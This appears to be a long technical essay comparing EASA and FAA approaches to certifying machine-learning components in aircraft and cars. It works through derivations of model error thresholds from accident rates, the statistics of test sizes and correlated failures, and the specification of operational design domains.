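EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They provide "detailed specifications" on trustworthiness in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and EASA expects them to "maintain the current level of safety". According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), they also allow "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

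Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation. Meanwhile, EASA can apply the concept paper's objectives to single projects, for example through special conditions. The UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* is a special condition that draws on EASA's framework because the existing specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning.

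EASA (2026) released a third issue of the concept paper in June, for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to symbolic AI, which uses explicit logic or knowledge. It also covers Level 3 systems, where the human may be remote or absent.

Objectives such as these usually need an industry standard that explains how to meet them. For ordinary aircraft software, both the FAA and EASA accept DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), so a manufacturer can follow one process for both. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been working since 2019 on an equivalent for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It uses the W-shaped process and EASA's terms "learning assurance" and "ML constituent".

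*Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compares seven other documents, including EASA's guidance, AMLAS and the French white paper, with the objectives planned for the standard. Only three covered more than half of those objectives. Because the documents were measured against the committee's own list, the result shows how much the standard would add to existing guidance, but not whether the additions make aircraft safer.

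The standard is late. When SAE International and EUROCAE presented *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) to the FAA in August, the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from a ballot that had ended in April, and it aimed to publish in June 2026. The working group's page on EUROCAE's site, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Reports with supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027. The standard's title has also become more modest, changing from "guidelines" in the presentation to "considerations".

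The draft covers only supervised learning that is completed before deployment, at levels up to DAL C. Engineers must analyse the hazards first, and they cannot use the standard if the analysis calls for level A or B, which apply to failures that could kill people. The committee plans to add other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in a later issue.

EASA has similar limits. Initially, it will accept no constituents containing items at level A or B, and Issue 2 restricts unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled training data, to level D. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, add in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that an applicant cannot lower a model's level merely because the model is a small part of a larger system. They wrote in 2025, when publication in mid-2026 still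 seemed realistic.

EASA and the FAA reportedly have different concerns about the draft. EASA needs it in time for its rulemaking and wants it to keep covering both aircraft and air traffic systems, as well as the whole development of a model. The FAA is concerned that the draft emphasises development processes rather than evaluation of the model installed in the aircraft.

### The Collins cruise-level network

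The FAA has no equivalent of EASA's list of objectives. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance favours learning from individual projects, starting with functions whose failure would do little harm. The FAA will begin with "learned" AI, which is fixed before deployment, rather than "learning" AI, which keeps changing afterwards. The roadmap also cautions against treating AI as a person, because responsibility must stay with the people who design the system.

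An applicant with a novel design can ask the FAA to agree on how to show compliance. They record the agreement in an issue paper, which applies existing rules to the particular case. Collins Aerospace used this procedure for Recommended Cruise Level, a function that suggests the best altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can calculate the recommendation but needs a lot of computation, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network.

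The function only advises the pilot, who decides whether to change altitude. Collins and the FAA classified it as DAL D, the lowest level that still carries assurance requirements. They chose an undemanding function so that they could work out what evidence a neural network needs without exposing flights to much risk.

Collins began with a white paper that described the network's architecture, intended use and ODD. The paper also explained how the company had collected and prepared the training data and how it had trained the network, including the tools and settings it used. It gave test results on accuracy, reliability and compliance with the requirements for the advisory function. After reviewing the white paper, the FAA agreed to a method of compliance and approved an issue paper, number SP06883WI-Q.

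The issue paper settled how Collins can use such evidence to meet existing airworthiness requirements for this function. It applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for types of aircraft equipment. Assurance for the network was not relaxed even though it is a small piece of software inside a larger product.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom (Darren Cofer) works for Collins, call the project a pathfinder and conclude that the existing process can certify novel ML algorithms. That conclusion is somewhat broader than the case, because the agreement concerns a small network at level D whose advice the pilot can reject. They also publish no error rates or acceptance limits, so other applicants can learn what kinds of evidence Collins offered but not how good the results had to be.

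The function is also favourable because, as with the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, a conventional algorithm exists for it. Engineers can presumably use that algorithm to calculate the right answer for any valid combination of inputs and compare the network's output with it. They can't calculate the right answer for a camera image of a runway, so they have to get it from a person, a simulation or another measurement.

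### Six characteristics of a finished model

In a series of technical meetings with industry, the FAA described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model can reliably meet its operational requirements. It expects applicants to use these characteristics to write requirements for each system, then provide evidence that the deployed system meets those requirements. The table's example requirements and comparison with EASA's objectives are illustrations and do not come from the FAA or Collins.

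| Characteristic | Meaning | Example for a cruise-level network | Related EASA objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data | Same level as the algorithm in 98% of the data | LM-05, LM-09 |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | No recommendation if the aircraft's weight is outside the permitted range | LM-10, LM-13 |
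| Expected error | Statistical measure of error when the model makes predictions | Wrong level for at most 3% of new cases | LM-04, LM-14 |
| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the output is | 99% confidence that the 3% limit holds | LM-04 |
| Sensitivity | Change in the output when an input changes slightly | A 1% change in weight moves the recommendation by at most one level | LM-12, IMP-09 |
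| Data completeness | Modelling data cover the valid range of inputs | Examples in every band of weight and air temperature | DM-07, DM-08 |

"Precision" here does not have its usual ML meaning, the share of a detector's reports that are correct. The definition of behaviour is also awkward, because if the network recommends an altitude the aircraft cannot reach, that output counts as intended behaviour as long as all the inputs are within the ODD. Engineers would have to catch it through the limits on precision and error, which treat all mistakes alike unless someone sets a stricter limit for dangerous ones.

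Every characteristic has a counterpart in EASA's framework, so the regulators differ more in how they use the measurements than in what they measure. The FAA's approach has the applicant state the characteristics required of the deployed system and show that it has them. EASA's framework makes the same measurements part of a longer process, in which the applicant must also justify the steps that produced the model.

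### What each kind of evidence can miss

The best argument for the FAA's emphasis on the finished model is that only this model is used in flight. Many of EASA's objectives require an applicant to describe, document or analyse something, and the applicant sets many of the acceptable levels. A company could therefore keep excellent records, meet every level it had set, and still deliver a model that often fails to detect runways in haze. For ordinary software, regulators can point to the long safety record of aircraft built under process standards. Learning assurance has no comparable record, so confidence that a good learning process leads to a safe model rests mostly on engineering judgement.

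Learning assurance does include evaluating the finished model, contrary to the charge that it ignores this step. According to SAE and EUROCAE's presentation to the FAA, their draft takes a "performance-based approach", in which system-level requirements guide performance, data quality and process, and safety depends on meeting performance thresholds. EASA's W-shaped process also ends with tests on the aircraft's own hardware. An applicant could still set the thresholds too low, but the FAA's six characteristics don't specify numbers either. Both approaches need a separate argument for why a given error rate is safe enough.

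The main argument for EASA's side is that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process", as EASA (2026) told an Asia-Pacific conference of aviation authorities. An invented example shows why this matters even to someone who cares only about the result. A supplier must show an error rate of at most 2% on 1,000 test images. A network with a true error rate of 3% has about a 3% chance of passing by luck. But if the supplier trains ten such networks from different random starting weights, and their errors are independent, it has more than a one-in-four chance of getting at least one that passes, which it then delivers.

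An evaluator who sees only the chosen network and its score cannot tell it apart from a network that passed at the first attempt. With the training records, the evaluator would see the other nine networks and could demand a test on new images, which the chosen network would probably fail. The stability analysis of the learning algorithm that LM-11 requires would also expose the problem if the ten networks behaved very differently.

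The FAA's practice largely meets this objection. Collins had to describe its data and training as well as its results, and one of the six characteristics, data completeness, is a property of the data rather than the network. An FAA evaluator could also insist on a fresh test set that the applicant has not seen. This would defeat the supplier's trick even without a record of the training, if the applicant gets only one attempt. But someone must still establish, using more than test scores, that the new data represent operating conditions.

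EASA in turn relies on evaluation when it cannot inspect the process. If a company buys a trained model from a supplier that did not follow the W, EASA lets the company use the supplier's documents to meet the training objectives, which apply in full only if the documents are inadequate. If the product is an inference model that has already been verified on a target platform, the buyer does not repeat the verification of the trained model, but it prepares its own test data and applies the objectives for the inference model. This resembles what the FAA asks for, although the buyer still depends heavily on the supplier's documents.

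The balance between the two kinds of evidence should depend on the function. For the cruise-level network, engineers can generate as many test cases as they need, across every valid combination of weight and temperature, and an algorithm supplies the correct answers. Details of the training then add little to a thorough evaluation. For a runway camera, engineers can't list the valid inputs or generate the correct answers at will, so an evaluator has to rely much more on records of where the images came from, who labelled them and whether the developers had already seen them. Similarly, EASA allows test data to come entirely from a high-fidelity model if the network is a substitute for that model, but otherwise prefers real-world data.

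Manufacturers sell aircraft in both markets, so they cannot simply choose the approach that suits their function. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that manufacturers will have to certify the same component twice, at a cost that could keep ML out of aircraft altogether. They propose joint pilot projects and wider use of the existing agreement under which the FAA and EASA accept each other's findings. They also advise that, until the regulators agree, companies build ML components in a modular way that can satisfy whichever requirement is stricter.

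## Turning an accident rate into a model threshold

EASA and the FAA both let the applicant decide how low a model's error rate must be. The applicant has to derive that rate from the risk allowed for the whole vehicle, but published examples, such as Hawkins's stop-sign detector, usually omit the calculation. Two papers from 2025, one on a car that keeps itself in its lane and one on an aircraft that warns its pilots of no-entry signs, show most of their steps. Readers can check the printed numbers with a calculator, and several fail that check.

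### Writing the requirement down

In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) consider a car 1.8 metres wide driving at 31 metres per second (112 km/h) on a US highway with 3.7-metre lanes. A trained model finds the lane markings in each camera image. A tracker uses them to estimate the car's distance from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers.

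The York group first tries EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax), a small set of sentence patterns such as "when [condition], the [component] shall [response]". Written this way, the requirement is that when markings are visible, the detector must pass the positions it detects to the tracker. A detector that placed every line a metre too far left would comply. The pattern has no slot for an error limit or a failure probability, though an engineer can still add them.

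The other candidate is FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool. An engineer writes a sentence with fixed fields (when the requirement applies, what triggers it, which component, by when, and what must be true), and FRET translates it into a logical formula that other programs can check. The York group considers FRET suited to deterministic components and extends its template with fields for probability and data. The example in the table adapts the group's perception requirement, with an invented context and confidence level.

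| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Context (part of the ODD) | On a straight highway in sunshine, |
| Condition | when lane markings are visible, |
| Metric | the error in the car's sideways position |
| Relation and acceptance criterion | shall not exceed 0.66 m |
| Number of inputs | for more than 143 consecutive frames, |
| Probability of failure | with a failure probability below 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, |
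| Confidence | at 95% confidence |

The criticism of FRET was soon out of date, because in December 2025 Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues added a probability field to the tool (*Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*). They placed the field after the trigger, so that the probability applies only to the response. If the probability covered the whole sentence, a detector that never worked could still satisfy "if an aircraft enters the runway, report it" with high probability, because aircraft rarely enter the runway. The extended tool could express 313 of 370 published requirements, and all 21 that the aerospace company RTX supplied for a system that helps aircraft taxi, take off and land.

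One of the RTX requirements specifies a detection probability greater than "0.99%", but its formal version has 0.9999. The tool cannot determine which number the engineers meant. It also cannot confirm that a lower-level requirement is strict enough for the one above it, so somebody has to calculate that. According to *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), users can arrange requirements as parents and children, but this creates no logical link between them.

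### From the highway to four thresholds

The York group starts from a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one in 100 million hours. It divides this limit among the car's parts using published component failure rates and a risk budget from Mobileye's *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Car | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
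| Perception | Sideways position wrong by more than 0.66 m for at most 143 frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | Extrapolate from earlier markings for at most 0.94 seconds |
| ML component | Limits on position error, on false detections (with a 30 cm threshold to exclude debris and scraps of paint), on missed markings, and on runs without a detection (fewer than 94 frames) |
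| Model | Accuracy at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995, average squared position error below 0.66 m |

A centred car has 95 centimetres of lane on each side, so a limit of 66 centimetres is plausible, although the short paper omits the calculation behind it. If 94 frames take 0.94 seconds, the camera records 100 frames per second. At that rate, the car moves 31 centimetres between frames, so 143 frames cover 44 metres.

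The limits on consecutive frames are the best part of the derivation. A lane detector can fail for one frame without consequences, because the tracker bridges the gap, but a second and a half of wrong positions can steer the car out of its lane. Deriving the model's four thresholds from those limits is the difficult step.

### Checking the thresholds

The group converts the 94-frame limit into a per-frame limit of at most 79.8% of frames without a detection. This conversion is valid if frames are independent. The probability of 94 frames in a row without a detection is then 0.798⁹⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the same figure that the group later allows for a run of errors.

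But frames taken 31 centimetres apart show almost the same stretch of road, so glare that hides the markings in one will probably hide them in the next. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) assumes that images are strongly correlated within a metre of driving and have little correlation left after ten metres. The 94 frames cover 29 metres. The permitted share of frames without a detection falls from 79.8% to 48% if there is one independent view per metre, and to 0.07% if there is one per ten metres. The threshold therefore depends heavily on a correlation that the case study does not measure.

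The 79.8% also includes frames in which the model correctly reports nothing because the road has no visible markings. Where the paint has worn away for 30 metres, even a perfect detector breaks the 94-frame limit. More training can't fix this, so engineers would have to restrict the roads on which the system operates or give the car another way to find its lane.

For wrong outputs, the group does try to account for correlation. It assumes that the failure probability grows by 5% with each frame and requires the cumulative probability over 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. From this it concludes that the model may fail on at most 2.7% of frames, which means an accuracy of at least 0.973. The paper does not print the formula, but the 2.7% comes out if each frame's failure probability is 1.05 times that of the frame before, and one multiplies all 143 together:

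0.027 × (0.027 × 1.05) × (0.027 × 1.05²) × … × (0.027 × 1.05¹⁴²) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

From the 76th frame on, these factors exceed 1, and the last is about 27, so they cannot be probabilities. Capping them at 1 reduces the product to about 10⁻⁵⁹, and the same safety limit would then permit failures on 24% of frames.

That more lenient figure is no safer to use, because growth of 5% is far too slow. It implies that a model which has just failed has only a 2.8% chance of failing again a hundredth of a second later, on a nearly identical image. If each failure instead had a 99% chance of leading to another, the probability that a given frame begins a run of 143 failures would be about 0.027 × 0.99¹⁴², or 0.65%, which is ten million times the limit. To meet the limit with the same 2.7% error rate, the chance of a repeated failure, which an accuracy test doesn't measure, would have to be below 88%.

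The group derives a threshold of 0.973 but adopts 0.889 as a "practical lower bound", citing mitigations elsewhere in the architecture and the results of offline validation. This raises the permitted error rate about fourfold, from 2.7% to 11.1%. The mitigations may well exist, but the paper does not quantify what any of them contributes, so a reviewer cannot tell whether 0.889 is enough or why 0.85 would not be.

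The group also requires developers to eliminate systematic failures, and to repeat the safety process if validation reveals any reproducible failure. A trained network that no longer changes always gives the same output for the same image, so all its errors are reproducible. Taken literally, this rule forbids the 11.1% error rate that the accuracy threshold permits.

The recall and precision thresholds have a similar problem. The group obtains both by looking for combinations of errors that satisfy the 79.8% and 2.7% limits. The chosen thresholds of 0.910 for recall and 0.995 for precision do not enforce the 2.7% limit, even though they are stricter than the lowest values the limits alone would allow (0.88 and 0.87). In an invented example of 1,000 frames, a model makes 850 correct detections, 84 misses and 4 false detections, and correctly reports nothing in the other 62 frames. Its recall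 is 0.910, its precision is 0.995 and its accuracy is 0.912, so it passes all three tests with errors on 8.8% of frames.

The position threshold fails in a simpler way. Average squared error is measured in square metres, so a limit of "0.66 m" is not well defined. If it means 0.66 square metres, the typical error can be 81 centimetres. More importantly, no average limits the largest error. A model could be perfect on 850 frames of a 1,000-frame drive and wrong by two metres on the other 150, all in a row. It would pass with an average squared error of 0.60 square metres, although the requirement above forbids errors over 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames.

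The units also don't match, because the calculation limits the probability of failure over one run of 143 frames, while the safety target is per hour. An hour contains about 2,500 separate such runs. At 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ each, the probability of failure is at least 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 150 times the limit for the entire car.

So the thresholds do not follow from the accident rate. The upper part of the chain still holds, because the limit of 0.66 metres for 143 frames does not depend on any of these calculations. Engineers could test it directly by replaying recorded drives and looking for longer stretches with a larger error. The template is still usable too. It has a field for the number of inputs, but the four model requirements leave it empty and so lose the information about runs. Shahbeigi and colleagues defer the full derivations and the treatment of confidence to later work, and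 a corrected version could keep the same structure.

### An aircraft warning that may miss one sign in 5,000

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center attempts the same task for a much less demanding target. In aviation, a quantitative safety objective is an upper limit on the average probability of an event with harmful effects, and the limit is lower for worse effects. As in the car industry, engineers have traditionally set such limits only for hardware.

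Pai justifies assigning a failure probability to a trained model as well. The network is deterministic, but its inputs vary, so its failure probability is the total probability of the inputs on which it is wrong. This probability depends on both the model and its operating conditions, so the same network has a different failure probability at a foggier airport.

The example is a system that alerts pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The pilots are already looking for such signs, so a missing alert counts as a minor failure, with an objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed detections. An aircraft passes two of these signs on an average flight, so Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000.

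The network examines 12 images of each sign, and the component confirms the sign if at least six contain a detection. It therefore fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image, and the images are independent, then

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai requires p to be at most 0.1, which is a recall of 0.9. This lowers the probability of missing a sign to 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit.

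The model's threshold depends heavily on the rule for combining images. The network could miss about 17% of images if the rule required five detections, but only about 8% if it required seven. A lenient rule also makes false alerts more likely. The analysis leaves out false alerts, and Pai concedes that this makes the requirements too optimistic. The analysis also assumes a working camera, no corrupted data and no objects that look like a no-entry sign.

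One of the derived requirements conflicts with the rest. It allows at most 18.7% misses in any set of 12 images, which means no more than two. A network that exactly met the 10% limit would miss three or more images in about 11% of sets, although the confirmation rule allows six misses.

Independence is again the weakest assumption. At the speeds and distances in the example, the aircraft has roughly 1.2 seconds to collect its 12 images. Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated, but argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting requirements as long as nobody uses that assumption to verify them. Pai also describes the resulting requirements as the tolerable worst case.

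A network can meet its recall requirement and still far exceed the limit on missed signs if its misses are correlated. Suppose it misses 10% of images, as permitted, but the misses have a correlation of just 0.1 within each set of 12. Under the beta-binomial, a standard model for correlated trials, a sign would be missed about 0.8% of the time, which is 40 times the limit. If the network missed the same 10% of signs in every image, perhaps because they were dirty, its recall would still be 0.9, but the rate of missed signs would be 500 times the limit.

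The method still works because Pai keeps the original requirement on the whole component. Engineers must still show, using realistic sequences of images, that it misses fewer than one sign in 5,000. About 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a single miss would show this with 95% confidence, which is a large but feasible test. The recall of 0.9 is then a target for developers, and an error in deriving it wastes their time but does not leave an unsafe system undetected. The York group's target of 10⁻⁸ per hour has no comparable test.

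### How much testing a low rate requires

If failures occur independently at a constant rate r, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, engineers need this probability to be at most 5%:

T ≥ −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

For a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, T is 3 × 10⁸ hours, or about 34,000 years of continuous driving without a failure. A thousand test cars would need 34 years. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 × 10⁸ hours.

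Gottschalk and colleagues estimated the cost of showing that a perception system is safer than German drivers in 2019, who caused at most one death per 250 million kilometres. They allowed for a margin over human safety and for causes of death other than perception. Even their most favourable case required 1.5 trillion labelled images, costing about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's annual output. They acknowledge that several of their factors are guesses, but the test would still be unaffordable if one of them were wrong by a factor of ten.

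The car industry does use this kind of test for milder hazards. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains an ISO 21448 example about automatic emergency braking. The acceptance criterion is that the system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Engineers divide the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of such collisions, apply safety factors, and use the Poisson distribution to obtain a test distance. If the average were one collision per million kilometres (an invented figure), they would need to test the system over three million kilometres without a false intervention.

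The criterion is strict because most needless braking does not end in a collision, but it is also lenient because emergency braking cannot prevent every rear-end collision. Betschinske and colleagues also reviewed proposals for reducing the required driving distance. They found that all had gaps or other serious shortcomings and that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

Correlated images also reduce the value of ordinary test sets. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) considers a traffic-cone detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. The method expresses this as a belief of 0.9558 that the claim holds, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. The uncertainty is tiny because the sample is large, so the method adds more, by an amount that is a matter of judgement, to reflect doubts about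 data quality.

Some of that judgement can be replaced by calculation if engineers know how the images were collected. If n images come in clips of m images each, and errors within a clip have correlation ρ, the sample is worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent images. With clips of 50 and a correlation of 0.5 (both invented), the 2,440 cones count as 96. The lower 95% limit on recall then drops from about 95% to 92%. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe a broader proposal by Herd and Burton, who would adjust performance metrics for the sample size, for how well the data cover the operating conditions, and for calibration, meaning whether the model's confidence scores match how often it is right. Such adjustments make a threshold more honest, but they cannot turn a few thousand images into evidence for a rate of 10⁻⁸.

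### Redundancy and shared errors

The usual solution to the testing problem is to combine several subsystems. Suppose two detectors each miss an obstacle in one encounter out of 10,000, and the car hits it only if both fail. If their errors are independent, both fail in one encounter out of 100 million. Testing the pair directly would take about 300 million encounters. Testing each detector separately takes about 37,000, at slightly higher confidence to allow for two tests. The Mobileye paper relies on this argument. It calculates that direct validation would take over a billion hours, equivalent to recording 3.3 million cars for a year, and instead assumes that its sensing subsystems fail almost independently.

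The assumption has to be nearly perfect. For two detectors that each fail with probability p, and whose failures have correlation ρ,

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p at 10⁻⁴, a correlation of only 0.0001 doubles the probability that both detectors fail. Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations between image classifiers and found values near 0.60 even for networks with different designs, training data and starting weights. At that correlation, both detectors fail in about 6 of every 100,000 encounters. The second detector then prevents fewer than half of the first one's failures, whereas it would prevent all but one in 10,000 if their failures were independent.

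These experiments used handwritten characters and small images, and the networks' error rates were far above 10⁻⁴, so the 0.60 figure may not apply to rare failures on roads. The experiments do show that training networks separately does not guarantee that their errors are independent. Penalising shared errors during training reduced the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks worse. Giving each network a different simulated sensor worked better, but did not reduce the amount of testing needed by as much as independence would.

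Cameras and radars probably share fewer weaknesses than two camera networks do, but engineers still have to measure how often the camera and radar fail together. For rare failures, this again takes a lot of data. Errors within one sensor's output can also be linked. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* reports that a camera system's errors in position and velocity were correlated, so a car that misjudges where an object is may also misjudge how fast it is moving.

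The 12 images in the aircraft system are also a form of redundancy, since one network produces an output for each. The requirement allocated to the model can be relaxed only as far as those outputs are independent. Outputs from one network on nearly identical images are less likely to be independent than outputs from two separate networks.

### Counting the errors that can cause a crash

Ignoring harmless errors can also make an allocation less demanding, without assuming independence. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, count a perception error as relevant to safety only if it changes the car's decision. If the car needs a gap of 60 metres, perceiving a 50-metre gap as 70 metres counts because the car fails to brake, but perceiving a 100-metre gap as 130 metres does not, because the decision stays the same. They then multiply the rate of severe errors by the proportion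 of driving time in which such an error would cause a collision.

Using drone recordings of German motorways, the paper estimates that about 20% of severe misses, where the car fails to detect another vehicle, lead to a severe accident. Human drivers there have a severe accident every 130,000 hours. To reduce that to one per million hours, a car could make at most one severe miss every 200,000 hours. The paper considers false alarms much less important in this setting, because a phantom object would badly hurt someone only if it caused hard braking for more than a second with another car close behind.

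They also ran the calculation in reverse, starting from a published lidar detector with a recall of around 90%. In 1.4 hours of recordings it produced 17 frames with severe misses, which the model converts into a collision every 25 minutes. Pai's system has nearly the same recall and supposedly misses one sign in 20,000. The detectors do different jobs, and the lidar calculation assumes that every vehicle ahead is stationary and that nothing compensates for a missed frame. Still, the comparison shows that a recall of 90% means little until engineers specify how the system uses the detections.

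The 17 frames came from three misses. Counting misses instead of frames would lengthen the estimated time between collisions to more than two hours. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores how long each miss lasts. In the simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car following another avoided more collisions as its detection rate rose to about 75%, but higher rates did not help further. Even with a low detection rate, it could avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) therefore proposes describing errors by their size and their pattern over time.

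Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, build a safety argument from such patterns. They begin with a limit on the probability of a crash caused by misperception and divide it among dangerous situations, such as a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. They use analysis and experiments to establish which sequences of errors would make the car turn too early, for example missing a vehicle within 20 metres in at least 30% of frames. They then break down the limit for each situation into how often the situation arises, how often the dangerous sequence occurs in it, and how often that sequence leads to a crash. They also divide the sequences by conditions that affect only perception, such as weather, and derive limits on particular errors in single frames.

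Suppose the left turn has a budget of 10⁻⁸ crashes per hour, the critical situation arises once in ten hours, and half of the dangerous sequences end in a crash (all invented figures). A dangerous sequence may then occur in at most one in five million critical turns. This requirement covers only the errors that matter and is 20 times less demanding than the hourly figure, but demonstrating it directly would still take 15 million critical turns. To derive a rate for single frames, which a developer could test in an afternoon, engineers must also know how errors in successive frames depend on each other. Salay and colleagues make that step an explicit claim in the argument, so engineers have to supply evidence for it, whereas the York thresholds depend on it without stating it as a requirement.

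## Describing the operating conditions completely enough

A limit on a model's errors applies only in the conditions engineers have stated. York's lane-centring requirements, for example, apply "under all ODD conditions". If the operational design domain (ODD) leaves out a condition the car will meet, the model can satisfy every requirement without being tested in that condition, and then fail in it. This is true whether engineers derive thresholds, write data requirements, prove properties or follow EASA's learning assurance process.

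### From the aircraft's domain to the component's

Engineers usually write an ODD as a taxonomy, which is a hierarchy of attributes with a range of values for each. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Friedrich Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) adapt a table format from a car-industry standard, ISO 34503. They apply it to PYCASX, an experimental system that uses neural networks to advise pilots how to avoid other aircraft. These are some of its rows:

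| Group | Attribute | Status | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Altitude | Included | 10,000 to 66,000 feet |
| Scenery | Structures | Excluded | Any |
| Environment | Adverse weather | Excluded | Any |
| Environment | Range of position broadcasts | Included | At least 20 nautical miles |
| Dynamic elements | Vertical rate of the other aircraft | Included | −5,000 to 5,000 feet per minute |

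The system must work in every combination of included values, and nobody may operate it in a condition that is excluded. Engineers assume that anything missing from the table makes no difference, and they must validate that assumption later.

Some entries in the table are weak. "Adverse" weather is undefined, so a tester can't decide whether light icing falls inside the domain. The description of PYCASX restricts it to European airspace, but the table allows every latitude and longitude. The method requires the description and the table to agree, so its consistency check should have revealed this mismatch.

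EASA calls this table the system's operational domain and reserves "ODD" for the ML component. To derive the ODD from the operational domain, Werner and colleagues first decide which attributes matter to the component's function. For example, VCAS, a component of PYCASX, advises pilots to climb or descend. Latitude is irrelevant because VCAS can resolve a conflict anywhere, but flight rules matter because they affect how aircraft behave and therefore how the data are distributed. A separate warning system handles buildings and terrain.

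The next step is to translate each attribute into what the component perceives. VCAS responds to the difference in altitude between two aircraft, so absolute altitude can be left out. The largest relevant difference depends on the vertical rates and the warning time. If each aircraft can climb or descend at 5,000 feet per minute and the warning time is 40 seconds (an assumed figure), the range of altitude differences must extend to about 6,700 feet. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) similarly starts from the data a component can encounter, and contrasts this approach with the scenarios that carmakers use.

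Engineers then add sensor properties, such as resolution and noise, and search existing data sets for further attributes that could affect learning. Two extra columns in the component's table list each attribute's expected distribution and the sensor that supplies it. The component's operational design domain (ODD) can be wider than the system's, because training on a wider range can make a model more stable.

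Finally, experts check that the ODD is complete, meaning that no safety-relevant attribute is missing. Werner and colleagues consider a universal list of attributes infeasible and claim only that their procedure reduces the risk of leaving one out. They report that it produced a more detailed ODD than others published for collision avoidance. More detail does not establish completeness, since a table can specify altitude to the nearest foot and still have no row for an aircraft that broadcasts the wrong altitude.

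### Ten attributes, ten million cells

Even when the list of attributes is complete, collecting enough data is hard because the component has to work in every combination of their values, or cell. The earlier example of ten attributes with five values each gives almost 10 million cells. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 10% of pedestrians in each cell, engineers would need 29 independent images per cell without a single miss, or about 283 million images in total.

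| Change to the domain | Cells |
|---|---|
| None | 9,765,625 |
| Rule out snow and sleet in the two warmest of five temperature ranges | 8,203,125 |
| Drop one attribute | 1,953,125 |
| Drop four attributes | 15,625 |
| Divide each attribute into ten values instead of five | 10,000,000,000 |

The constraint on snow is safe because nobody will drive through snow at 30°C, but it removes only 16% of the cells. Dropping an attribute removes 80%, but it is safe only if the attribute makes no difference to the model, and deciding that takes more judgement.

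### Adding one condition at a time

In their lane-centring study, Shahbeigi and colleagues propose building the ODD from partial operational domains (PODs), each of which describes one set of conditions. Engineers start with a simple one, POD0, such as a straight motorway on a dry, sunny day, and write the model's performance requirements for it. They then change an attribute that affects the model, for example by replacing sun with rain, to create POD1. A merge step combines the two into a tree that has both sun and rain under "weather". The engineers continue until the merged tree covers every condition relevant to the model, and link each requirement to the PODs in which it must hold.

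They also tag each attribute they judge irrelevant, so that a reviewer can compare the merged tree with the full ODD and see what they left out. If a new POD reveals another attribute that matters, they update the tree and the requirements.

The merged tree can look more complete than it is. With ten attributes of five values each, engineers who change one attribute at a time from POD0 need only 41 PODs to include every value. The tree then lists all 50 values, although no POD combines rain with night. Engineers could see that this combination is missing if they kept the separate PODs alongside the tree. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues more generally that complex domains need richer descriptions than trees. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the detailed specification of PODs to later work and do not measure how much of the ODD their examples cover.

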